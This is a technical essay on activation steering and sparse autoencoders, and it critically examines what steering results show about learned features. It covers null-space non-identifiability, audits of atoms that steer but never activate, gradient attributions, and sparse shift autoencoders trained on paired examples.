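When a latent steers badly, its atom may be wrong, or the researcher may have picked the wrong latent, relied on a poor label or used an unsuitable steering strength.

Steering strength is the easiest to check. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested coefficients up to 20. In a model with 9 billion parameters, 2.7% of the tested latents at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36 still hadn't responded. The study had already discarded latents with almost no effect on the next token, so the unresponsive ones weren't simply inert. A test with one upper limit for all layers would wrongly count many latents at layer 36 as failures. Jedryszek and Crook's fixed strength of 5 units could have caused similar errors.

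A latent chosen only by detection is often the wrong one for steering. The AI agents that Tan and colleagues tested could see which latents were active on a text but couldn't try steering with them. The agent that chose the most selective latents scored 93 out of 100 for selectivity, close to the 99 for latents chosen by human experts. But its latents scored only 30 on steering, compared with 58 for the experts' latents. Part of this gap arises because some of the experts' latents came from public steering demonstrations, where somebody had presumably already checked that they worked.

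Feature splitting adds to the problem, because one concept may have several usable latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that selecting the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best method. Latents whose atoms closely resembled a probe's direction for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well. If one latent fails to steer the model, that therefore doesn't show that the dictionary lacks the concept.

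A poor label needs a different test. For the label "primary", the researcher could predict that steering will make the model continue as if it had just read that word, and check whether the model outputs "school" rather than "primary". If this prediction succeeds on fresh prompts, the label was incomplete and the atom may be sound.

The atom itself becomes the most likely cause of poor steering only after these checks. Comparing it with another direction that produces the concept at the same layer also helps. In AxBench, ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 and 0.401 with a single direction per concept, so adding one direction can work at those layers even though the autoencoder scored low. However, many different directions can produce the same behaviour, so ReFT-r1's success doesn't show that its direction is the true feature.

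Jørgensen and Hansen got much better results from dictionaries in the same public collection, so at least some of those atoms were good enough for steering. But they also changed the concepts, so nobody knows how many of AxBench's original 500 concepts have a good atom in the dictionary under a different label.

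## What a steering result shows about a feature

Steering can succeed or fail for reasons other than whether the atom is correct. Later layers may respond in the same way to many different changes to the activations. A latent may stay inactive when a feature is present, even though steering with its atom can produce that feature. An edit that works on one prompt may have a different effect on another.

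### Many directions with the same effect

Suppose a model's activations have two coordinates, and its tendency to write about bridges depends only on the first. Adding (1, 0) then raises this tendency by the same amount as adding (1, 5). Someone who measures only how often the model mentions bridges can't tell which of the two vectors is the bridge direction.

The same argument works in any number of dimensions. Write o(h) for the model's logits, the scores from which it computes the probability of each possible next token. For a small push,

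o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

where J, the Jacobian, lists how fast each logit changes with each coordinate of the activation. If Jn = 0 for some vector n, then J(v + n) = Jv, so v and v + n have the same effect. The vectors with Jn = 0 form the null space of J.

The size of the null space depends on what the researcher measures. A judge's rating of how strongly a text expresses a concept is a single number. To a first approximation, it changes along only one direction in activation space, so its null space has 767 of the 768 dimensions. The full list of logits has tens of thousands of entries, more than the activation has dimensions, so its null space may contain only the zero vector.

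A partly wrong atom can pass a test that measures only the target effect. Suppose the effective direction is (1, 0) and the atom is (0.6, 0.8), with cosine 0.6. Adding 10 units of the effective direction moves the activation by (10, 0). Adding 16.7 (10/0.6) units of the atom moves it by (10, 13.3), which has the same target effect. Researchers usually tune the strength for each latent, which would hide the difference between the atom and the effective direction.

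The extra 13.3 units might change something else, such as the language of the answer. A test that also measures off-target effects could then detect the problem. But under superposition even a correct atom can have off-target effects, so such an effect doesn't prove that the atom is wrong.

Directions can have the same effect without resembling each other. In 768 dimensions, 100 mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of 0.1 with the effective direction. Steering along any of them at ten times the strength would move the activation just as far along the effective direction, and would have the same effect if the model still responded linearly to such a large push.

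Successful steering is still evidence about an atom. A random direction in 768 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.036 with the effective direction, so it would need about 28 times the strength for the same effect. Training chose the atom for reconstruction, not for its steering effect. If the atom works at a moderate strength and random directions of the same length don't, it very probably has a substantial component along something the model uses. But the result can't distinguish a cosine of 0.6 from a cosine of 1. The evidence is also weaker if the researcher tried thousands of atoms and reported the one that worked.

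### Adding random vectors to a steering vector

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, formalized the null-space argument and tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each of five traits, including formality, sentiment and truthfulness, they computed a steering vector v by averaging the difference in activations over 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They then steered the models on 100 other prompts with v and with v + r, where r was a random unit vector orthogonal to v, and used classifiers to score the answers for the trait.

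They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated scores as equivalent when d was below 0.2. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d was 0.12 on Llama and 0.13 on Qwen. Chance alone would produce an average d of about 0.11 between two independent sets of 100 answers, so r had no detectable effect on the traits.

But v is present in both conditions, so the result shows only that adding r has no noticeable effect. It doesn't show whether a very different direction could have the same effect as v. The angle between v + r and v depends on the length of v, which Venkatesh and Kurapath neither scaled to 1 nor reported. If the length were 10, adding r would turn v by only 6 degrees, too little to expect the answers to change.

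A separate test measured how the logits changed when a perpendicular vector as long as v was added to it. This is a much larger change, since it turns the steering vector by 45 degrees. For formality on Qwen, steering with v moved the logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by another 40.9. Across the ten combinations of model and trait, the added vector had between 0.54 and 1.05 times the effect of v, whereas a vector in the null space would have had no effect.

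Venkatesh and Kurapath instead compare adding the vector with replacing v by a random vector of the same length. Adding the vector changed the logits 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as the replacement did, which they take as further evidence of equivalence. But replacing v with a perpendicular vector of the same length moves the activation √2 times as far as adding that vector. If every direction mattered equally, the ratio would therefore be 1/√2, or 0.71. The ratios for Qwen are close to this value, at 0.67 to 0.73. Llama's are lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, so the added vectors may have been somewhat less disruptive there.

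It is also unclear how much v changed the traits. The paper plots classifier scores for steering strengths from zero upwards, but gives no effect size for steering compared with no steering. If v had little effect on a trait, v and v + r would score alike for that reason.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also extracted a second vector for each trait by principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which activations vary most. For sentiment on Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54 but gave similar scores (Cohen's d = 0.19), which they describe as their most striking case of equivalence. However, the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the method could just as well have returned the opposite vector. The simplest explanation for the similar scores is that neither vector changed them much.

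In two further tests, the differences exceeded the paper's own limit. With 50 random vectors per trait, the average Cohen's d was between 0.24 and 0.29 for three of the ten combinations. In a comparison across prompt types, it reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute the 0.7 to noisy classifiers, but Cohen's d divides by the spread of the scores, so noise should lower it.

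### Whether one null space serves every prompt

The theorem has a gap that matters more than these measurements. J depends on the prompt, and two steering vectors are equivalent only if they have the same effect on all prompts, so n must lie in the null space of every J. If the output depends only on the first of two coordinates in one prompt and only on the second in another, each J has a nonzero null space, but only the zero vector lies in both.

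For example, the final normalisation step in models such as Llama and Qwen divides the activation by its length, so lengthening the activation just before this step doesn't change the output. The activation's own direction is therefore a null direction. But this direction differs from token to token, so adding the same vector at another token would change the output.

Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the prompts share a null space, and estimate its size from the activations of 200 prompts. They counted the directions along which these activations varied substantially, found 57 to 63 out of 4,096 for Llama, and concluded that the rest have no measurable effect on the output. But this count measures where activations vary, not what the later layers respond to. With 200 prompts, at most 199 directions can show any variation, so the method would count at least 95% of Llama's activation space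 as null even if the later layers responded to all of it. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't verified the link to J. Their published null-space shares of 94% and 86% also don't follow from their stated formula, which gives 98.6% and 93.2%.

The experiments add little to the argument, but its main conclusion doesn't depend on them. A behavioural score is a single number, so it leaves most of a steering vector undetermined. More prompts and more detailed measurements of the output narrow the range of possible vectors, but nobody has shown by how much.

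### Rules that pick out one direction

A researcher could add a rule that selects one vector from all those with the same effect, such as taking the shortest. For a given J and a given change in the output, the shortest vector is unique, but it may not be the true feature.

In the earlier example of overlapping features, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). If the later layers detect feature 1 perfectly, with the detector (1, −0.75), then adding d₁ raises their reading by 1. The shortest vector with the same effect is (0.64, −0.48), which has length 0.8. It points in the direction of the detector, so it suppresses feature 2 as well as strengthening feature 1. The shortest vector also depends on the prompt, because J changes, and on the choice of units, because rescaling a coordinate changes which vector is shortest.

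Another rule is to move the activation only in ways that occur in natural text. A formula that Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, use to analyse linear probes gives such a direction. For a detector w and the covariance matrix Σ of the activations, it is

v = Σw/(w · Σw)

v is the average change in the activation that accompanies a rise of 1 in the detector's reading. If the two features in the example vary independently, the formula gives exactly d₁, the true direction, which the shortest-vector rule fails to recover.

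Recovery depends on independent feature strengths and the right detector. If the feature strengths have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the formula returns d₁ + 0.5d₂. Because "dog" never occurs without "animal", the formula would add some "animal" to the "dog" direction. An absorbed atom contains the same mixture for the same reason. Both rules give a unique answer, but uniqueness only makes the result reproducible. Choosing the true feature requires information about which changes belong together, and paired examples can supply some of it.

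### Atoms that steer but never activate

Steering also does not test whether the latent detects the feature, because it adds the atom directly and bypasses the encoder. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) compares detection and steering in a small network where the true features are known. It is a July 2026 preprint by one independent researcher.

The network compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions, and after training it represents 22 of them well. Bal trained TopK autoencoders with 128 latents on its activations, a good one with k = 4 and a deliberately poor one with k = 13. The audit pairs each feature with the atom that has the largest absolute cosine to it and counts a cosine of at least 0.90 as recovery. Each pair then goes through three tests:

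- Activity: how often the latent is active when only that feature is present.
- Ablation: how much the feature's output falls when the latent is set to zero, divided by the average change in the other outputs.
- Steering: how much the feature's output rises when the latent is set to a fixed value on activations without the feature, divided in the same way.

In the good autoencoder, ablating a latent changed the intended output a median of 169 times as much as it changed the other outputs. In the poor one, the median was zero because 17 of the 22 latents never activated for their features.

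According to the abstract, "up to 77%" of the features that passed the 0.90 threshold were causally inert. That figure is 17 out of 22, but the 22 include every matched pair, whether or not it passed. The text identifies only one of the 17 as above the threshold, with a cosine of 0.92. Across three training runs at k = 13, only 11% of features passed on average, which is two or three of the 22. Most of the 17 latents therefore had atoms that didn't match their features well, so it is unsurprising that they stayed off.

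Bal later retrained both autoencoders with software settings that make the results exactly repeatable:

| | k = 4 | k = 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Features that passed the 0.90 bar | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Of these, latent never active | 2 (9%) | 3 (17%) |
| Median ablation ratio | 134 | 68 |
| Median steering ratio | 38 | 17 |

These percentages do refer to features that passed. This time the poor autoencoder recovered 18 features instead of two or three, a far larger change than the variation between the original runs. Bal attributes the change to the retrained model converging to different weights, but that hardly explains why recovery improved so much.

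### Whether the matching hid a better atom

The five inactive latents in the rerun have the same explanation. In the good autoencoder, features 1 and 8 point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.9998. Atom 78 points along feature 1, and its latent was active whenever feature 1 appeared. Because the matching ignores sign, it was also the best match for feature 8, with an absolute cosine of 0.9997. The latent can't be negative, so it never activated for feature 8, and ablating it had no effect. Manually setting it to a negative value raised the output for feature 8, with a steering ratio of 310. The other four cases had steering ratios between 143 and 261.

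Bal concludes that a feature can be impossible to monitor but easy to steer through the same atom. This is true of atom 78 and feature 8, but the autoencoder uses atom 78 for feature 1, never for feature 8. Steering against atom 78 produces feature 8 because features 1 and 8 are opposites. With signed matching, the cosine between atom 78 and feature 8 would be −0.9997, and feature 8 would not count as recovered by this atom.

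The dictionary may well contain another atom that points along feature 8 and does activate for it. It has 128 atoms for 22 features, and autoencoders with non-negative codes often learn both an atom and its near-opposite. The audit would not show a second atom with a cosine of 0.999, because atom 78 has a slightly larger absolute cosine. Bal assumes that the autoencoder learned one atom for each pair of opposites, but does not report the best positively aligned atom or how well the autoencoder reconstructs feature 8 alone, either of which would settle the question.

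On a Windows computer, the count for the poor autoencoder changed from 3 inactive latents out of 18 to 4 out of 19. The additional latent doesn't involve opposite features. Its atom had a cosine of 0.924 to its feature, but its reading repeatedly fell just short of the k largest. This is a true mismatch between atom and encoder, but it is a single borderline case, and tiny rounding differences between software versions were enough to change the result.

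The general distinction between detecting and steering doesn't depend on this audit, because absorption also produces it in language models. Bal is therefore right that a latent used as a monitor needs activity and ablation tests, and that an atom used for steering needs a steering test, because passing one kind of test doesn't guarantee passing the other.

### A small audit of GPT-2

Bal also applied the method to a public autoencoder for GPT-2 small, with 83 concepts ranging from astronomy to beekeeping. The model's true features are not known, so the audit instead uses the average activation over eight prompts about a concept minus the average over eight other prompts. It also lowers the threshold to a cosine of 0.5.

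Seven concepts passed, but one of their matched latents (14%) never activated for its concept. With so few cases, the underlying rate could be anywhere from under 1% to almost 60%. Ablating a latent changed its own concept's tokens a median of 1.6 times as much as other concepts' tokens. The confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 5.3, so the ablations may not have been specific at all.

The same atoms were often the best match for unrelated concepts. One atom was the best match for eight of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Bal suggests that the dictionary has too few separate directions for these concepts, but also mentions that the estimated concept directions may be inaccurate. The second explanation seems more likely. An average over eight prompts is noisy, and any direction along which GPT-2's activations vary a lot would appear in many of the differences by chance,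 with either sign, and the eight matches did include both signs.

### Activity scores and the effects of interventions

Researchers usually choose a latent because its activity correlates with a concept, and then expect an intervention on it to change that concept. Guo and colleagues conclude that this correlation, even when measured on unlimited text, generally doesn't determine what the intervention will do.

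In the simplest of their examples, two coordinates are always equal, so every activation has the form (X, X), and the model's output is the second coordinate. A probe on the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, with a slope of 1. But pushing the activation along the first coordinate has no effect, because the later layers depend only on the second. No amount of natural text could reveal this, since the two coordinates never differ in it. The on-distribution rule would move both coordinates together and produce the expected effect, but it would not show which one the model uses.

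Correlations, differences between class averages and probe coefficients all have this limitation. What they leave out is how the output responds to changes that natural text doesn't contain. For a model whose weights are available, the gradient supplies this information. If an intervention changes the activation h by Δ(h), its first-order effect on an output F, which Guo and colleagues call the attribution, is

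the average of Δ(h) · ∇F(h)

where ∇F(h) is the gradient, the list of rates at which F changes with each coordinate. One backward pass per prompt is enough to compute it.

They compared attributions with probe coefficients on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using tasks such as naming a country's capital. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer. In the median case, the attribution was only 3–5% as large as the probe coefficient. Some of the gap may come from noise, because they fitted the probes within groups of 3 to 11 similar prompts, and noisy slopes tend to be too large. However, they report that checks for sampling noise support the same conclusion.

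The attribution predicted the effect of small steering pushes almost perfectly. It still predicted the correct sign for nearly all latents when the push equaled the latent's maximum activation. At five times the maximum, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most latents. Steering demonstrations often use pushes at least that large, such as the clamp at ten times the maximum that produced the Golden Gate Bridge answers, so a gradient calculation can't replace those experiments.

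For ablations of single latents, the attribution predicted the right direction of change in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%. The probe scored below chance partly because it reads only the final token. It therefore predicts exactly zero for a latent that is active only on earlier tokens, and a prediction of zero counts as wrong.

The choice of score also affects which latents a researcher would pick. In 16 of 28 comparisons, the attribution ranked the latent with the largest steering effect first. A specialised method for finding important features did so in 3, and the probe coefficient in 1. In one example, which Guo and colleagues selected after seeing the results, the prompt is "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that the specialised method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised the probability from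 35% to 40%.

These results help explain why latents that detect a concept often fail to steer towards it. However, attribution doesn't test a latent's label, because a latent with a large attribution changes the probability of an answer but may do so for a reason unrelated to the label. Guo and colleagues also note that an attribution doesn't show whether a latent is the only mechanism behind a behaviour.

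### The same edit in different contexts

The gradient can vary from prompt to prompt, so one latent can have many different effects. In the ablation experiments mentioned earlier, Hoang and colleagues used three autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 latents. They compared a latent's effects on the logits across up to 64 contexts. If the logit changes all point in roughly the same direction, the latent has a single reusable effect.

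The experiments covered two groups of latents. "Value-like" latents came from the RAVEL test and help control a fixed fact, here the country a city belongs to. "Pointer-like" latents were active on at least 90% of the examples in a task whose answer depends on the prompt. In one task, the model sees a sequence of random words twice and, during the second pass, has to give the word that followed the current word the first time. Other tasks involved looking up labels, applying rules with invented words, and translating from examples.

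Single effects were rare in both groups:

| Latents | Number analysed | Single direction |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, all three autoencoders | 239 | 3 |
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 |
| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 14 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 |

The effects of value-like latents more often lay near a few directions. This was true of 14% with ReLU, 36% with TopK and 30% with Matryoshka. Among the pointer-like latents, 74 had widely scattered effects and 159 fitted none of the categories.

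The pointer-like latents still affected the model's accuracy. Ablating nine TopK latents together reduced accuracy on the label task from 100% to 18%, while ablating nine others with similar activity left it at 94% on average. A steering test for a copying latent should use a separate predicted word for each prompt, such as the one that followed the earlier occurrence of the sequence, because the latent promotes different words in different prompts.

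Labels may often predict an effect even though few latents have effects that point in a single direction. The comparison uses all 256,000 or so logits, most of which have nothing to do with the label. Suppose ablating a latent always lowers the logit for "France", and this drop makes up half the length of each effect vector, while the rest of the vector is unrelated from one prompt to the next. The effects then have a cosine of only 0.25 with one another, even though the predicted change occurs every time.

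The categories also depend on thresholds that Hoang and colleagues chose, and many latents fitted none of them, including 62% of the value-like ReLU latents. The tests covered one layer of one model and measured what happens when a latent's usual contribution is removed. Adding a large multiple of the atom could have a more uniform effect, because it might outweigh the influence of the context. Even so, the variation is a reason to doubt that all prompts share one large null space, since later layers that respond differently to the same edit in different prompts need not ignore the same directions.

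### Interpreting the outcome of a test

The table assumes that the researcher wrote down a prediction in advance and used the standard controls.

| Outcome | What it supports | Explanations that remain | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering has the predicted effect, and random directions and other atoms don't | The atom has a substantial component along something the model uses for the concept | The atom mixes several features; the effect occurs only at unnatural strengths or on the tested prompts | Measure off-target effects; repeat at ordinary strengths and on new kinds of prompt |
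| Two different vectors have the same effect | The test can't distinguish them | They share an effective component; neither has much effect | Compare each with no steering; remove the shared component; measure more of the output |
| Steering works, but the latent is inactive when the concept is present | The atom can produce the concept | Absorption; a mismatch between encoder and atom; matching that ignored the sign | Look for a positively aligned atom whose latent does activate |
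| The latent is active and ablation has the predicted effect, but steering doesn't | The model relies on the latent's usual contribution in those contexts | Unsuitable strength; an effect that depends on the prompt | Vary the strength; predict a separate result for each prompt |
| The latent is active, but neither ablation nor steering has an effect | At most, the latent detects the concept | Other latents carry the same information; the model doesn't use it for this task | Ablate related latents together; compute attributions on other tasks |
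| Steering has a consistent effect that the label didn't predict | The atom affects the model, and the label fails as a prediction | An incomplete label; an atom that mixes features; a strength outside the normal range | Write a new prediction and test it on fresh prompts at several strengths |
| Steering makes the text break down | The model is sensitive to a push of this size in this direction | Excessive strength; an atom that disrupts many features at once | Lower the strength until the text is fluent, then repeat the test |

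## Recovering steering directions from paired examples

The descriptions "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" each contain five concepts and differ in three. If a model represents concepts as directions, subtracting one description's activation from the other's cancels the shared shape and object and leaves the sum of the three changes. *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) applies dictionary learning to such differences, so that sparsity applies to what changed between two texts rather than to everything present in one.

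Pairs can also contain variation that single activations lack. The "dog" feature never occurs without the "animal" feature, so a dictionary that absorbs the "animal" direction into its "dog" atom can represent both with one active atom instead of two. But subtracting the activation for "the animal slept" from the activation for "the dog slept" should leave roughly the "dog" direction alone.

### The sparse shift autoencoder

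The method has five steps:

1. Collect pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. Nobody has to label which ones.
2. Take the last token's activation at the final layer for each text, x and x′.
3. Compute the difference Δ = x′ − x.
4. Train an autoencoder on the differences.
5. Use its atoms as steering vectors.

The encoder and decoder are both linear, apart from the offsets b and c:

z = W(Δ − b) + c

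Δ̂ = Dz + b

There is no ReLU, because a concept can weaken as well as strengthen. Training minimises the average of ‖Δ − Δ̂‖² while keeping the average number of non-zero latents to at most β. In practice, Joshi and colleagues limit the L1 norm instead and fix each atom's length at 1.

This autoencoder needs latents only for concepts that differ within some pair. If the directions of these concepts are linearly independent, which requires that there be no more of them than dimensions, a linear encoder can recover every change exactly, so there is no amortisation gap.

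### The theorem

The identifiability theorem has five conditions:

- Activations are a linear function of the concepts' strengths.
- The directions of the varying concepts are linearly independent.
- The observed changes span as many dimensions as there are varying concepts.
- For each varying concept, every other one changes in some pair in which the first stays fixed.
- For any set of concepts that change together, the sizes of the changes have a continuous probability density, so they don't keep to a fixed ratio or a few fixed values.

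The first three guarantee that the learned atoms span the same space as the true directions, but each atom may still mix all the concepts. If β also equals the true average number of changed concepts, the five together guarantee that the atoms match the true directions up to order and scale.

The last step of the proof comes from earlier work by Lachapelle and colleagues. Suppose a latent responds to both concept 1 and concept 2. It is then non-zero whenever either concept changes, because the fifth condition rules out exact cancellation. By the fourth condition, some pairs change one concept and leave the other fixed. The latent is non-zero in those pairs even when a latent that responds to only one concept would be zero, which raises the average count above β.

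The changes don't have to be few. With three concepts, every pair could change two of them, as long as all three combinations occur.

In steering, "up to order and scale" means that each atom changes a single concept, but the researcher can't tell from the training which concept it changes, in which direction or by how much. Adding a positive multiple of the language atom, for example, might turn French into English or English into French. The researcher therefore still has to try each atom at several strengths and read the output, or use a few labelled pairs to identify its concept. Because the method uses activations instead of outputs, it can distinguish vectors that have the same effect on behaviour.

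### Two concepts that always change together

Suppose language and gender have perpendicular directions a₁ and a₂. If every pair changes both, by varying amounts, the differences spread across the plane containing a₁ and a₂. Almost any two atoms in that plane can reconstruct each difference with two latents, just as the true atoms can, so neither the loss nor the sparsity limit distinguishes the true ones. If both always change by the same amount, the differences lie on one line, and a single atom along a₁ + a₂ can reconstruct them all.

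Adding pairs that change only language and pairs that change only gender solves the problem if the sizes of the changes vary. It may not if every change has size 1. Suppose a third of the pairs change language, a third gender and a third both:

| Pairs | Non-zero latents with atoms along a₁ and a₂ | Non-zero latents with atoms along a₁ and a₁ + a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Language only | 1 | 1 |
| Gender only | 1 | 2 |
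| Both | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The wrong dictionary scores as well as the right one, and it scores better if joint changes are more common than changes of gender alone. This is absorption again, but in the differences between paired examples. The L1 limit used in practice helps in this example, because the average L1 norm is 1.33 for the true atoms and 1.61 for the wrong ones. However, the theorem doesn't cover that version of the method.

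The word pairs in the experiments, such as English to French, are binary contrasts like those in the example. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a recovery theorem applies to a model's activations only if its assumptions hold or a robustness result covers their violation. The tie shows that no robustness result could cover every set of binary pairs.

### Agreement between runs

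Joshi and colleagues first tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B. They measured agreement between training runs with the mean correlation coefficient, which pairs the learned directions one to one and averages the absolute correlations. The baseline is the same autoencoder without the sparsity limit.

| What differs within pairs | Varying concepts | With sparsity limit | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 1 | 0.995 | 0.985 |
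| Masculine to feminine | 1 | 0.993 | 0.961 |
| False to true answers (TruthfulQA) | 1 | 0.952 | 0.885 |
| Language, gender or both | 2 | 0.991 | 0.936 |
| English to French, or English to German | 2 | 0.991 | 0.928 |
| Shape, colour and object in short phrases | 135 | 0.906 | 0.661 |

The first three datasets each have only one concept, so they can't test whether the method separates concepts. Joshi and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement between runs, so these scores are somewhat inflated.

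The last dataset, which looks like the hardest test, probably violates the theorem's second condition. Each attribute has ten values, and each concept is a contrast between two of them, which gives 45 contrasts per attribute. If each colour has its own direction, "red to blue" plus "blue to green" equals "red to green". The 45 colour contrasts then span at most nine dimensions, and all 135 contrasts span at most 27. The score of 0.906 is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't explain it.

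The high baseline scores are also surprising, because without a sparsity limit the atoms could be any mixture. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the model's coordinates already separate some concepts. When they scrambled the coordinates with a dense invertible matrix, the baseline fell to 0.63 on the French and German pairs and 0.55 on the phrases, while the sparse version stayed at 0.99 and 0.90.

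The most direct support for the theorem comes from synthetic data that meet its conditions. The data had ten known concepts, up to seven of which changed in each pair. The correlation with the true changes was 0.993, compared with 0.769 for the baseline.

### Comparison with known concepts

A revised version of the paper, *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. It compares latents with concept labels instead of with another run, and adds ordinary sparse autoencoders and supervised linear probes as baselines. These are the correlations for Gemma-2-2B:

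| Dataset | Sparse shift | Gemma Scope | TopK | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, gender or both | 0.890 | 0.839 | 0.827 | 0.856 |
| French or German | 0.905 | 0.576 | 0.554 | 0.775 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.728 | 0.776 |
| Sycophancy | 0.707 | 0.634 | 0.590 | 1.000 |
| Refusal | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.569 | 0.900 |
| Gender and profession in biographies | 0.823 | 0.739 | 0.566 | 0.973 |

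The sparse shift autoencoder beat the other unsupervised methods on every dataset, though its lead over Gemma Scope on refusal is smaller than the variation between its own runs. Probes trained on labels outperformed it on all four real datasets. Its large lead on French and German shrank on Pythia-70M, where it scored 0.709 and a public sparse autoencoder scored 0.697. On sycophancy in Pythia, it had the lowest score of any method.

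These autoencoders had as many latents as the activation has dimensions, because nobody knows how many concepts vary in real text, whereas the theorem assumes exactly one latent per varying concept. In a separate test, adding more latents than varying concepts lowered the correlation on the word pairs from 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.76, but steering accuracy rose. This result does not fit well with the paper's argument that better identification leads to better steering.

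### Steering on held-out pairs

To measure steering accuracy, Joshi and colleagues held out pairs of texts that differ in a single concept. They added the matching atom to the first text's activation and computed the result's cosine similarity with the second text's activation. The sparse shift atoms gave the highest similarity, and their advantage was clearest on the two datasets where two concepts vary. An English-to-French atom learned from words for professions also worked on words for household objects, where atoms from ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines.

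Differences between methods are more informative here than the cosines themselves, because the two texts' activations may be similar before steering. For example, if the first text's activation has length 10 and the second differs from it by a perpendicular vector of length 2, their cosine is already 0.98.

In the revised paper, Joshi and colleagues also tested steering on generated text. They picked the atom whose latent correlated best with gender labels in the biographies, added it at Gemma's last layer, and counted pronouns in three continuations per prompt. For "The physicist worked late in the laboratory to", all three continuations used mostly male pronouns without steering and female pronouns at strength 2. Across the prompts, Gemma Scope's atom had to be added at a higher strength to produce female pronouns.

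The continuations suggest a narrower effect than a change of concept. At strength 2, the physicist worked late "to her latest scientific breakthrough", with "her" where the sentence needs a verb. At strength 5, one continuation began "sheathe the sun in silence" and went on to describe a man, and another began with the Japanese for "she". Only a normalisation and the output weights follow the last layer, so steering there mostly makes certain tokens more likely. We would expect "sheathe" if the atom favours tokens that spell "she". Pronoun counts can't distinguish this effect from a representation of a woman that earlier layers could use. In a test on Llama, the cosine with the target was highest at the last layer and also high around layers 13 to 15. The directions may therefore be usable earlier in the model, but the test didn't measure generated text.

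### Altering the model to fit a dictionary

Joshi and colleagues impose conditions on the data, and Nelson and colleagues on the autoencoder. A third possibility is to change the language model.

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) keeps a trained autoencoder fixed and trains small additions to the language model's weights, so that the model predicts text better when it runs on the autoencoder's reconstructions. The later layers then receive exact sparse combinations of atoms. In the paper's scaling tests, only the layers after the autoencoder changed, so the autoencoder's input activations and codes stayed the same. Adaptation helps the model use the dictionary but does not separate features that are mixed in one atom.

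*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) proposes almost orthogonal features as a way to make isolated interventions. Barez and colleagues summarize the method as training the language model and the autoencoder together, with an orthogonality constraint on the atoms. They conclude that each activation then has a unique feature representation and that the features can be reliably recovered.

In the altered model, low coherence limits one source of off-target effects, because adding α units of one atom changes the reading along any other atom by at most α times the coherence. Low coherence also guarantees that sufficiently sparse codes are unique, but when there are many more atoms than dimensions, this guarantee covers only very sparse codes.

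Neither benefit carries over to the original model. Suppose its features are d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Training could move d₂ to (0, 1) and adjust the next layer to compensate, leaving every output unchanged. Adding (0, 1) would then strengthen only feature 2 in the altered model, but in the original it would also suppress feature 1, because (0, 1) = 1.25d₂ − 0.75d₁. Comparing the two models' outputs on ordinary text would not reveal this difference.

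Training can also change the features themselves. An orthogonality constraint discourages an absorbed "dog" atom because that atom overlaps with "animal". The altered model could satisfy the constraint by separating the two concepts, or by giving dogs their own direction that no longer includes "animal". Either way, the dictionary describes the altered model, which is enough for a developer who deploys that model but not for someone investigating why the original behaved as it did.

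### The cost of paired data

Using paired examples doesn't require changing the original model, but it does require some knowledge of what varies between the texts. Joshi and colleagues argue that suitable pairs are easy to obtain, and suggest using posts with their replies or even two texts drawn at random. Their language-model experiments used deliberately contrasting pairs, and using random pairs would probably remove most of the method's advantage. If two unrelated texts each have 40 active features, their difference can have 80, which makes it less sparse than either activation. Across many such pairs, almost any concept can vary, so the number of varying concepts may again exceed the number of dimensions.

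Useful pairs must therefore share most of their content, and no two concepts can change together in every pair. Someone has to ensure that the pairs meet these conditions, even if nobody labels them individually. A researcher who can produce pairs that differ only in the target concept may not need an autoencoder, since the average difference gives the direction under the same linear assumption. The sparse shift autoencoder is most useful when each pair differs in a few unknown concepts, for instance when an editor has rewritten many texts.

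A method that learns from the differences between paired examples can't find a concept that never differs within a pair, because subtraction removes it. Ordinary sparse autoencoders appeal to researchers partly because they may find features nobody thought to look for, and much of that advantage is lost when the pairs are built around known contrasts.
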